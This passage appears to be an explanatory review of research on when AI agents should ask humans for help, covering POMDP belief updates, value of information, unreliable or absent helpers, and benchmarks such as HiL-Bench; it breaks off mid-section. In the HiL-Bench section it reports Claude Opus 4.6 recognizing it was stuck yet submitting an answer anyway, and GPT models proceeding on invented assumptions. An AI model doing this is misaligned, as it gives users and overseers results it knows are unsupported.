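# How AI agents should use human help when the helper may not cooperate

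## Asking for help and the ways a helper can fail

An AI agent is a program or robot that works on a task over many steps and chooses each step based on what it has observed so far. Such agents often lack a fact that a person could supply in a few words. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), a coding agent building an online checkout stops to ask whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The helper is the person the agent can ask, or a program standing in for that person. Much of the research on asking assumes that the helper replies, and replies correctly. Wang and colleagues also assume correct answers, to separate questions of timing from questions of trust.

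People in real buildings are less dependable. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) studies a robot that loses track of its position in an office building when crowds interfere with its imprecise sensors. The robot asks the occupants of nearby offices where it is, but they may be out, busy, or wrong.

A robot of this kind has a parcel to deliver. It must turn left if it is in the east corridor and right if it is in the west one. From its sensor readings, it estimates a 60 percent chance that it is in the east corridor and a 40 percent chance that it is in the west one. It is actually in the east corridor. It stops at an office door and asks which corridor it is in, and five things can happen.

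The occupant may say "east". A cooperative helper like this one answers the question to the best of their knowledge, and the robot should use the answer.

A robot that asks for help may get no reply. From the corridor, it can't tell whether the helper is absent, busy or unwilling. It then has to decide whether to keep waiting, try another door, or act on what it already has.

An off-task reply carries no information about what the agent asked or needs. For example, the occupant of an office may answer a robot's question by saying that the coffee machine is broken again. The robot should ignore the content of the reply, but it has learned that somebody is there and willing to talk. A clearer question might therefore get help, whereas waiting at an empty office would not.

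A cooperative helper can make an honest mistake because they may not know enough. A new employee, for example, may sincerely answer "west" and be wrong. The robot should weigh the answer by how often such answers are right and check it against its map or with a second person.

Someone may also say "west" knowing it is wrong, because they want the robot out of the way. The robot hears the same answer it would hear from someone who was honestly mistaken, but asking an easier question helps only if the person is confused. A good record is also weaker evidence against deception than against error, since a liar can choose when to lie. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, say that agents still need to learn to tell mistakes from intentional deviations, and point to older models of trust that separate a partner's competence from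 the partner's willingness to cooperate.

### Belief and the ask action

Planners usually model the robot's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) applied techniques from operations research to such problems in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A POMDP has sets of states (here, east and west), actions and observations. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. A reward function R(s, a) gives the payoff of each action in each state, and a discount factor makes later payoffs count for less. The agent never sees the state. It receives an observation o with probability P(o | s′, a), and uses its observations to maintain a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state.

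After each action and observation the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = k · P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by P(o | s′, a) then raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely and lowers that of the rest, and k makes the new probabilities add up to one.

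Rosenthal and colleagues model asking as another action, one that leaves the robot where it is, so the belief update simplifies to b′(s) = k · P(o | s, ask) · b(s), where o is the helper's reply or a special null observation for silence. A helper's reliability combines availability, the probability that the helper replies, with accuracy, the probability that a reply is correct when one comes. Both can differ from office to office, and a robot may have to estimate them as it goes. If the occupant's accuracy is 0.8 in either corridor, the answer "east" raises the robot's belief in east from 0.60 to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86.

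An off-task reply leaves the belief unchanged. If the complaint about the coffee machine is equally likely in both corridors, then P(o | s, ask) is the same constant c for every s, so k = 1/c and b′(s) = b(s). Whether a reply is off-task depends on these probabilities, not on its topic. If only the east corridor had a coffee machine, the same complaint would be strong evidence for that corridor and would not count as off-task.

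A helper's silence leaves the robot's belief unchanged only when helpers are equally available in every state. Rosenthal and colleagues ran a test problem in which one helper replied 70 percent of the time and another 40 percent. If the more available helper is in the east corridor and the other is in the west, an unanswered question lowers the robot's belief that it is in the east corridor from 0.60 to 0.43, enough to change which way it should turn.

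People fit the POMDP framework poorly in one respect. POMDP planners commonly deal with a noisy sensor by reading it again, since each reading is independent. But Rosenthal and colleagues point out that asking the same occupant twice yields the same answer. A robot that treated two answers of "east" from one 80-percent-accurate person as independent would raise its belief to 0.96 when the evidence supports only 0.86. When a helper turns out to be unavailable, their robot therefore stops asking and takes the best alternative action.

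### What asking costs

Models differ in how much they penalize a robot for asking a question, and the difference matters most when no one answers. Rosenthal and colleagues apply a fixed penalty if the person replies and none if the person does not, because they assume that someone who ignores a request was not bothered by it. That seems lenient, since a request can interrupt someone who doesn't answer it, and the robot has still spent time waiting.

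Wang and colleagues give the agent separate penalties for interrupting the person with a question, for using the person's time if they answer, and for each period the task stays unfinished. The person is free in each period with probability a, so if no other questions are waiting, a question waits 1/a periods on average, or four periods if the person is free a quarter of the time. Meanwhile, the agent can work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. If it finds the information itself, it can withdraw the question and incur only the interruption penalty for having asked.

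The situation may also change while an agent asks for help. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) gave an ask action to an agent that has to catch a moving target. The target keeps moving while the agent stands still to ask.

### What an answer is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a standard measure from decision theory to decide when a language-model agent should put a question to its user. Let V(b) be the expected payoff of the best action under belief b. If question q may bring any of several answers y, and b_y is the belief after answer y, then

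VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise acts.

Suppose the parcel robot gets a reward of 10 for a correct turn and −10 for a wrong one, as in the test problem of Rosenthal and colleagues. If it acts without asking, it turns left, and its expected reward is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking an infallible helper raises the expected reward to 10, so the answer is worth 8. Asking a helper with accuracy 0.8 raises it to 6, so the answer is worth 4.

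At accuracy 0.55 the answer is worth nothing, although it still carries some information. Hearing "west" from such a helper lowers the robot's belief in east to about 0.55, so left is still the better turn. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) states the general rule that information has no value when every belief it could produce leaves the agent's present choice optimal. Misdirection does harm when it is irregular or undetected. A helper who lied every time would be worth the full 8 to a robot that knew this, since the robot could assume the opposite of each answer.

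These figures are lower when the helper may not reply. If silence is uninformative and the helper replies with probability 0.1, a request to the 80-percent-accurate helper is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Under the accounting of Rosenthal and colleagues, the request can still be worthwhile because the expected penalty for asking shrinks in the same proportion. It is not worthwhile if the interruption itself carries a penalty of 1, whether or not the helper replies.

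Dong and colleagues restrict the possible answers to yes or no, or to a multiple-choice list, which simplifies the calculation of a question's value. The calculation also omits silence and off-task replies, so the agent values each question as though a usable answer were certain. Even when answers are guaranteed, a language model can overrate its questions. In a guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at the largest penalty tested, 0.20 per question, the agent that computed the value of its questions averaged −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with correct probabilities would not ask at an expected loss, so the model presumably overestimated the benefit of its questions.

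### Good's theorem and its conditions

An ideal reasoner can't expect to be worse off for asking if asking is free, because free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this in a 1967 note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had a version of the result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved the result independently in 1954.

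The parcel robot shows how the proof works. For each reply from the 80-percent-accurate helper and each turn, multiply the payoff by the probability of getting that reply in that corridor, and add up over the two corridors:

| Reply | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| "East" | 4 | −4 |
| "West" | −2 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | −2 |

A robot that doesn't listen must pick one column and take its total, so it can expect at most 2. If it listens, it can pick the better cell in each row and expect 4 + 2 = 6. Picking row by row never does worse than picking one column, because the robot can still choose the same column every time. The two expected totals are equal only when one column is best in every row, which is again the case where no reply would change the action.

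The theorem holds even if the helper is unreliable. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this in *Don't Look Now* with a bettor who can hear a free racing tip. The tipster may be hopeless, as long as the bettor has some opinion about how reliable the tips are. The guarantee holds only in expectation, so any particular tip may still mislead.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out what the theorem does need. The reasoner must update by Bayes' rule, then choose the best act, and be certain in advance of doing both. The inquiry must also not change what it is investigating. Skyrms's example is a film comedian who has to keep a match dry and, when he needs it, is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, a 2025 paper, adds a social version of this worry, citing work showing that when someone gathers information, other people's responses can leave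 everyone worse off. An agent that asks a seller which model it needs also gives the seller information to exploit.

For an agent with an unreliable helper, though, the problem is usually that the agent's probabilities are wrong. Good's inequality measures the value of information using the reasoner's own probabilities. It is guaranteed to hold for actual average results only if the agent's P(o | s, ask) matches how the helper really produces replies. If the occupant names a corridor at random and the robot obeys, the robot averages 0, although it expected to gain by asking and would have averaged 2 by not asking. *The benefits of being misinformed* (Roel and Staab, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion in an economic model, where misperceiving signals lowers the value of information for everybody, and people unaware that they misperceive tend to do worse than people who allow for it.

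Ahmed and Salow describe a harder case, in which the observer makes no mistake in reasoning. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance fixes its position only to within one step. If the hand points to 53, the observer learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer thinks "even" is two-thirds likely, although it is false. At every even position, a glance similarly favours "odd". An observer who can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar will therefore always buy the losing side after looking. This happens because the observer cannot tell exactly which evidence came in. Philosophers dispute whether a glance gives evidence of this shape, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge, though Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, also argues that free evidence is not always worth having. An agent reading a muddled reply may be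 in a similar position, because it has the words but cannot be sure what they mean.

An off-task reply that is equally likely in every state doesn't change a correct belief, so it can do harm only if the agent misreads it as evidence or if getting it uses up time or goodwill. Both happened in an experiment by Asmar and Kochenderfer. Their helper suggested random moves in the chase for the moving target, and one agent treated them as near-expert advice. That agent asked about 22 times per chase and needed 85 steps, against 35 for an agent without help. Another agent, which inferred the helper's quality as it went, asked 0.33 times per chase and did only slightly worse than the agent without help.

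### Three comparisons

To find out whether an agent uses help well, an experimenter has to test it with a cooperative helper and with one who fails, and compare both results with a no-help baseline, the result of a comparable agent that cannot ask. *Good Time to Ask* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reported all three results for a simulated robot that searches kitchens for objects such as an apple or a bowl and can ask a teacher to mark the target in its camera image. The later experiment by Asmar and Kochenderfer allows the same comparison for the agent that expected near-expert advice.

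| Experiment | No help | Cooperative help | Failing help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, share of searches that succeed | 35.2% | 70.9% | 4.8% (silence) |
| Asmar and Kochenderfer, average score per chase (higher is better) | −10.77 | −7.34 | −15.01 (random advice) |

The kitchen result is easy to misjudge without the first column. Success falls by 66 points when the teacher disappears, but about 36 of those points are a lost benefit that the unaided robot never had. The other 30 are over-reliance, because the asking robot does worse without its teacher than a robot that never had one. An experimenter who leaves out the last column will miss the over-reliance and report that asking doubled the success rate.

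The last column also depends on which failure the experimenter chose to test. The kitchen robot's helper was silent and the chasing agent's helper gave noisy answers, but neither helper was trying to mislead the agent.

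## How much cooperative help improves results

A cooperative helper can at least double an agent's success rate. The rate doubled for the kitchen robot of Zhang and colleagues, and robots searching unfamiliar houses have gained more than that. If the helper is always available and always right but an agent still fails for lack of a fact, the agent either didn't ask for the fact or didn't use the answer properly. This is a reason to improve agents' judgement about asking before worrying about unreliable helpers.

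### Help in unfamiliar houses

Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2022), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, simulated a robot that searches a house for an object, such as a mug in a kitchen. The robot first learned to navigate from detailed descriptions of its surroundings, then had to use sparse ones, which leave out the name of the current room and include only the 100 most common kinds of object. At each step it can move, stop, or ask an assistant for help. It can request a detailed description of its current location, a detailed description of the goal, or a subgoal, which is a nearer place to reach first, about halfway along the shortest route. The assistant is always present and knows where both the robot and the goal are.

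The robot learned when to ask through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical rewards and penalties. Each move or request brought a penalty of 0.01, and stopping in the wrong place brought a penalty equal to the remaining distance to the goal, so the penalty for asking was small compared with the penalty for failing. After training, the robot made 11 moves and about five requests per search.

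| Share of searches that succeed | New starting room | New kind of object | New house |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| Requests at random moments | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% |
| Requests at learned moments | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| Learned requests, but the assistant answers a random one | 81.1% | 71.2% | 16.1% |

Help doubled the robot's success rate when it started in a new room and raised it more than sixfold in new houses, where four in five searches still failed. Those searches failed mainly because the robot could not follow the good directions it received. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it a perfect ability to reach each subgoal, it succeeded in 92.6 percent of searches in new houses.

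Most of the gain came from having help at all. In new houses, requests at random moments account for 9.7 points of the 16.8-point improvement, and choosing the moments well adds the other 7.1. In familiar houses, good timing contributes a smaller share. This comparison somewhat understates the value of judgement, because the random version used the trained robot's number of requests of each type and always asked about the goal first.

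For the last row, Nguyen and colleagues trained the robot with an assistant who ignored its request and answered one of the three possible requests at random. Success fell by 4 to 7 points but stayed far above the no-help baseline. The replies were still on-task, because they were true and useful for the search even when they answered a different question. The robot could also adapt during training. It asked about the goal 2.7 times per search instead of once, presumably because one request no longer guaranteed an answer to that question.

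### Asking after the mistake

An agent can also ask too late. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past monsters to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels but could be anywhere in the test levels. The agent had learned to run right instead of to get the coin, an error called goal misgeneralization, so in the test levels it ran past the coin to the end wall. Its mentor was a second agent, trained on the test levels, that chose the next move whenever the first agent asked.

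The agent asked for help when its uncertainty crossed a threshold. The researchers measured uncertainty in five ways, all based on how strongly the agent preferred some moves to others. With each method, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked rarely. But it made most of its requests at the end wall, after missing the coin. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, even though it had never seen one there before.

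An agent that asked for help at random moments clearly beat all five uncertainty methods, and a separate program that flagged unfamiliar scenes only matched it. The researchers suspect that random asking works because some requests come early, while the mentor can still steer the agent to the coin.

To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained programs on the test levels themselves to decide when the mentor should take over. These programs beat every other method, and even the mentor playing alone. One received the game screen as input and called the mentor 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another received only the first agent's internal representation of the scene. It called the mentor near ledges, where coins often lay, but less often when a coin was present (6.1 percent) than when it was absent (13.4 percent). The researchers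 concluded that the first agent's representation did not include the coin. Its training had never required it to notice coins, because running right was always enough.

This is a serious problem for any agent that uses its own uncertainty to decide when to ask for help, because it can be confident about a situation it has misperceived. The same four researchers later built an open benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, for deciding when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert. They introduced it in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), a paper from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) in Berkeley.

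### Rewarding the question

Agents may not learn to ask for help on their own, even when they can't succeed without it. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) told a simulated household robot, for example, to put "the cup" on the coffee table in a home with several cups. The robot could send yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, location or size to a program that knew which cup the user wanted.

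The researchers trained a small model that takes in images and text. For each task, another language model worked out which questions would identify the right object, and the robot earned rewards for asking them, making progress and finishing. The robot succeeded in 89.8 percent of tasks in new scenes and 65.2 percent of tasks with new combinations of ambiguity. When the same model instead learned by imitating about 40,000 successful examples, it succeeded in 48.2 and 34.1 percent. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, succeeded in 25.2 and 19.8 percent using camera images, without training on the task.

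When the robot was rewarded only for finishing, it never asked anything and never succeeded. Rewards for intermediate steps, such as picking up the right cup, raised its success rate to 34.9 percent in new scenes. The robot did well only when it was rewarded for the questions themselves. It then asked about 2.6 times the minimum number of questions in new scenes, which a person at home might not put up with. Versions that were allowed more questions succeeded more often.

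### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether leading language models know when to ask. Half of its 300 tasks are in software engineering and half are in writing database queries. The researchers began with tasks that top models could already solve, and annotators then planted 1,131 gaps in them, usually three to five per task. In 42 percent of the gaps, a fact is missing, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36 percent are ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22 percent are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

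Each gap has one exact answer, which the agent can neither look up nor reasonably guess. For instance, the annotators could not hide a setting of three retries, because an experienced developer would try that first. The researchers kept a task only if models passed at most 5 percent of the time without help and at least one model passed about 90 percent of the time with all the answers supplied.

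Agents find most gaps only as they work. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, resolved 63 percent of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the written request.

The agent asks for help by typing a question into a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model compares the question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the correct answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The tool always replies and is not designed to give false answers.

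The tool is stricter than most colleagues would be. It rejects a broad question that covers the right topic but doesn't identify a specific gap, and it answers only one part of a question about two gaps. In a validation test, it recognized only 91 percent of the questions that human annotators considered relevant. If that rate applied independently to each question, an agent that asked one good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers on the first try only 69 percent of the time. The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but the tool may still cause some of the failures on HiL-Bench.

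### The Ask-F1 score

Elfeki and colleagues score the questions separately from the finished work. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that those questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are on target. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 8 percent. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one, so the agent scores 14.5 percent. An ordinary average would give it 44 percent. An agent therefore can't earn a good score by asking about everything. If it had asked only the four useful questions, it would have scored 89 percent.

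Ask-F1 is a poor guide to whether the task will succeed. An agent that asks one good question about a task with four gaps has a precision of 100 percent, a recall of 25 percent and an Ask-F1 of 40 percent, but it will fail because a correct solution needs all four answers. The score also penalizes a needless question equally whether the helper is busy or waiting to be asked, a difference that a value-of-information calculation would take into account.

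### What the models did

Elfeki and colleagues counted a task as passed if the model solved it in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with all facts given | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
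| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

Pass rates fell by 51 to 81 points, even though the models could do the work and the answers were available on request. The drop was this large partly because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent that resolved each gap with a probability of 0.61, independently of the others, would resolve all four gaps in a task on about one attempt in seven.

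Every model did worse on the software tasks than on the database tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill a gap with a common pattern without detecting that anything is missing. Database tasks depend more on a company's own definitions, so a missing definition is easier to detect.

The model families failed in different ways. OpenAI's two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average, although most tasks had three to five gaps. They usually went ahead on a mistaken assumption. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column to represent "stable economic conditions" even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but nearly two-thirds missed their target, often because they were too broad.

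Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues report this in 45 percent of 20 database failures in which the model pursued the wrong goal or made something up, and had no way to ask for help. When it had a tool for asking, the share was still 40 percent, again of 20 runs. The pattern therefore seems real, but the sample is too small to show how common it is.

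### Training and instructions

The researchers also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about. On a task with four gaps, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15 percent chance of hitting a new gap, so these rewards encourage the model to ask quite freely.

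Training on database tasks raised the model's Ask-F1 on new database tasks from 18 to 46 percent and its pass rate from 11 to 24 percent. Training on software tasks raised its Ask-F1 on software tasks from 4 to 21 percent and its pass rate from 1 to 7 percent. Some of the skill carried over, since training on software alone raised Ask-F1 on database tasks to 30 percent, and training on databases alone raised it on software tasks to 12 percent. Each test set had only 30 tasks, so the 13-point rise in the database pass rate amounts to about four tasks. The transfer is still good evidence that the model learned something general about noticing gaps.

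Instructions can make an even larger difference. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (May 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks on complete coding products, which combine a model with software that manages its tools and instructions. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex passed 7 percent of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code passed 3 percent. The researchers then added an asking tool and detailed guidance, including warnings that the agent would fail if it did not ask. Codex's pass rate rose to 53 percent, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code reached only 15 percent, apparently because it still tended to infer answers from existing code instead of asking.

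The model inside Codex was the same before and after, so much of its initial failure came from a tendency not to ask questions rather than a lack of ability. Some of that tendency was probably intended, since the default software sometimes discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had begun to write code. This suits users who don't want interruptions.

Newer models have closed much of the gap. On the December 2026 leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 percent with the asking tool, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 percent, Grok 4.7 76.0 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 percent on the same leaderboard but scored 24 percent in the April paper, so the testing conditions must have changed somewhat, and the new scores are best compared with each other. Even so, the best score is now about twice that of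 the model that led in April.

### Getting the right answer and misusing it

An agent can fail even after asking a good question and getting a correct answer. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 everyday digital tasks, such as shopping and sending email, in nine simulated apps. An instruction may be ambiguous or impossible to carry out, or the agent may need the user's approval before it goes ahead. A language model plays the user. It has a list of facts that only the user knows, and it deflects questions about anything else, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself. The researchers checked 312 of its replies and found four errors.

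The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6 percent of the tasks. Chen and colleagues examined the reasons for failure in more detail with GPT-5.5:

| Condition | Tasks completed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| The agent must ask the user | 41.8% |
| The agent has all the user's answers from the start | 78.1% |
| The user refuses to give any information | 12.8% |
| Original tasks, with nothing missing | 85.3% |

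Several of the failures came after the user had answered correctly. Some agents followed the user's answer but forgot the original instructions. In one task, the agent has to order the items that the user's brother asked for, but the money he sent doesn't match their total price. If the agent asks about this, the user explains that the brother forgot to mention one more item. An agent that forgets the original instructions might then order only the extra item. Other agents asked several questions at once and matched the answers to the wrong questions.

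Agents seem to lose less from misusing answers than from failing to ask for them. GPT-5.5 scored 36 points lower when it had to ask for the facts than when it had them from the start. With all the facts supplied, it scored only 7 points below its result on the original tasks, partly because the altered tasks sometimes needed extra steps. Answers that arrive halfway through a task may be harder to apply than those supplied at the start, so misuse could lower scores by more than 7 points. But agents had asked only 37 to 40 percent of the necessary questions in the tasks they failed, compared with all of them in the tasks they completed.

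### Whether to fix the agent first

An agent benefits from a missing fact only if it asks for the fact, the helper supplies it, and the agent applies it correctly. If these steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of their probabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14 percent of the gaps in database tasks with a helper who always answered. With a helper who supplied the fact 80 percent of the time, it would have resolved about 11 percent, only 3 points fewer. If it asked as well as Claude Opus 4.6, it would resolve about 49 percent even with the less reliable helper. Developers can also retrain an agent, but have little control over its users.

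This argument was strongest in April 2026. A model that now passes three-quarters of the tasks on HiL-Bench must usually find every gap in at least one of its three attempts, so poor asking limits results less there than it used to. Real people's answers may limit them more. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026), 19 participants replied to agents that were planning, for example, drivers' schedules and nurses' assignments. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. If an agent asks for 90 percent of the facts it needs and a person supplies 57 percent of those, the agent gets about 51 percent. Perfect answers would raise that to 90 percent, compared with only 57 percent for perfect asking.

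However, agents still show poor judgement about what to ask in Zhou's planning tasks. The four leading models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32 to 41 percent of similar-sounding facts that made no difference. Incomplete replies could explain why the agents missed useful facts, but not why they uncovered useless ones almost as often.

HiL-Bench and the household robot's tests don't measure how an agent copes with a bad helper, because the answers to relevant questions are always correct. An agent that checks each answer scores no higher than one that believes every answer, and scores lower if checking uses up its time. The user in AppWorld-UL refuses to help in one condition, but Chen and colleagues did not compare the result with an agent that could not ask. GPT-5.5's score of 12.8 percent is therefore not enough to tell whether the model wasted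 effort on a user who would never answer. HiL-Bench includes a no-help baseline, but its helper never refuses.

Training with a perfect helper could even teach Qwen3 to rely too much on help, as the kitchen robot did. Qwen3 was rewarded for asking a relevant question regardless of how it used the answer, and it never had to work without an answer.

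## The case for estimating how reliable the helper is

The value of an answer depends on how reliable the helper is, which an agent often can't tell in advance. One proposal is to treat each reply as evidence from a source of unknown reliability, and to estimate that reliability from experience. Rosenthal and colleagues developed this approach for office robots in 2011. Other researchers have since applied it to household chores, to advice about which action to take, and to language models that consult one another.

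### A model of the people in the building

Rosenthal and colleagues call their model a human observation provider POMDP, or HOP-POMDP. It is an ordinary POMDP with three extra numbers for each person who can help. The person at location s has an availability αₛ, an accuracy ηₛ and a cost of asking. A question then has three possible outcomes:

P(correct answer | s, ask) = αₛ · ηₛ

P(wrong answer | s, ask) = αₛ · (1 − ηₛ)

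P(silence | s, ask) = 1 − αₛ

Asking the same person again gives the same answer, so the robot gets one useful question per person, and these three numbers determine how valuable that question is.

In the test problem, a robot takes a corridor that leads to office A with probability 0.75 and to office B with probability 0.25, and it can't tell which office it has reached. It must then turn, and the correct turn is different at each office. The correct turn earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. The robot can ask the occupant of either office where it is, and loses 1 if they reply. A robot that doesn't ask should turn as if it were at A, and can expect 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5.

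Suppose both occupants are equally available and have the same accuracy η. A robot that follows their answer can expect 20η − 10, which is more than 5 only if η is above 0.75, meaning the occupant is right more often than the robot's own best guess. Asking also subtracts 1, so it is worthwhile only if η is above 0.8.

Both thresholds change if one occupant is in more often than the other. Suppose the person at A replies 70 percent of the time and the person at B 40 percent. The probability that the robot is at A and gets no reply is 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, and the probability that it is at B and gets no reply is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Silence therefore raises its belief that it is at B from 0.25 to 0.15 / 0.375 = 0.40. A reply raises its belief that it is at A from 0.75 to 0.525 / 0.625 = 0.84, before the robot takes into account what the person says.

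An answer of "B" can now change the turn only if the helper's accuracy, η, is above 0.84, because the answer has to outweigh a belief of that strength. If the robot asks, it gets silence with probability 0.375 and then expects a score of 2, and it gets a reply with probability 0.625 and then expects 20η − 11. Asking is worthwhile only if the weighted average of these scores exceeds 5, which requires η above 0.89. A robot that overlooked what it could infer from silence would keep using the threshold of 0.8. It would therefore ask a helper who is 85 percent accurate, and lose half a point per question on average.

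### Learning about people on the job

A robot new to a building doesn't know how available or accurate the occupants are. Rosenthal and colleagues let it find out while it works, with an algorithm called LM-HOP:

1. The robot starts with a guess about each person's availability and accuracy, and computes the best plan for those guesses.
2. Before each move, it draws a random number to decide whether to follow the plan or try a random action, which may be a question that the plan would not include.
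3. It acts and updates its belief about where it is.
4. If it asked and heard nothing, it lowers its estimate of availability for every person it might have been asking. If it got a reply, it raises those estimates.
5. After a reply, it also raises the accuracy estimate for the person at the location named in the answer, and lowers the estimates for the others.
6. It uses a chi-squared test to check whether the replies so far fit the numbers behind its current plan. If they differ significantly, at the 95 percent level, it adopts the new estimates and computes a new plan.

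The changes in steps 4 and 5 depend on the robot's belief. After t rounds, silence changes the availability estimate for the person at s from α̂ₛ to (1 − b(s)/t) · α̂ₛ, and a reply makes the new estimate b(s)/t higher than silence would. The estimates therefore change most for the people the robot was probably asking, and all changes shrink as evidence builds up. Step 6 saves computing time. The robot replanned only 20 to 30 times while learning availability, whereas earlier methods solved between a thousand and a million planning problems on a task of similar size.

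In the test problem, the robot estimated availabilities of 67 and 41 percent for people whose true figures were 70 and 40. Each estimate errs toward the other person's figure, as one would expect, because the robot divides the blame for an unanswered request according to where it believes it is. If it is outside an empty office B but assigns a probability of 0.75 to being at A, the occupant of A gets three-quarters of the blame. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that someone who is always in will take some of the blame for a colleague who is never in, so the estimates may never reach the true values. The accuracy estimates have a similar problem, because the robot grades each answer against its own belief rather than the truth.

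Learning can also lower the robot's score. Over 10,000 runs, a robot that knew the true availabilities and accuracies averaged 5.58 points, the learning robot averaged 3.02, and a robot that always followed its current plan, without exploring, averaged 4.74. Since a robot that never asks can expect 5, perfect knowledge of the helpers added only about 0.6 points per run, and the learning robot lost more than that through its random actions. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer the learning robot, because the one that never explored did very badly whenever it started on the path with the less available person. Learning should work better where help is worth more, or where the robot stays in one building long enough to stop exploring.

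Rosenthal and colleagues also planned a route through part of their own building, using availability data from a study of 78 offices. Their robot chose a longer path than usual because more of the people along it were likely to be in their offices. They compared the routes but did not report whether more deliveries succeeded.

### A helpful person in a hurry

HOP-POMDPs treat availability as a fixed property of a person. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) object in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* that this fails to separate a person's disposition from their circumstances. Some people are more inclined than others to help a robot, and almost everyone is less likely to help when busy. A robot that keeps a single number for each person will bother helpful people when they are busy. It also can't tell whether someone refused because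 they are generally unhelpful or because they were busy at the time.

To separate the two, Nanavati and colleagues had 140 people play an IT administrator in a virtual office with 31 rooms. The players walked from room to room doing maintenance jobs against the clock, with occasional breaks. Along the way, a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Across 1,260 requests, people ignored the robot 45 percent of the time, led it to the right room 29 percent of the time and declined 21 percent of the time.

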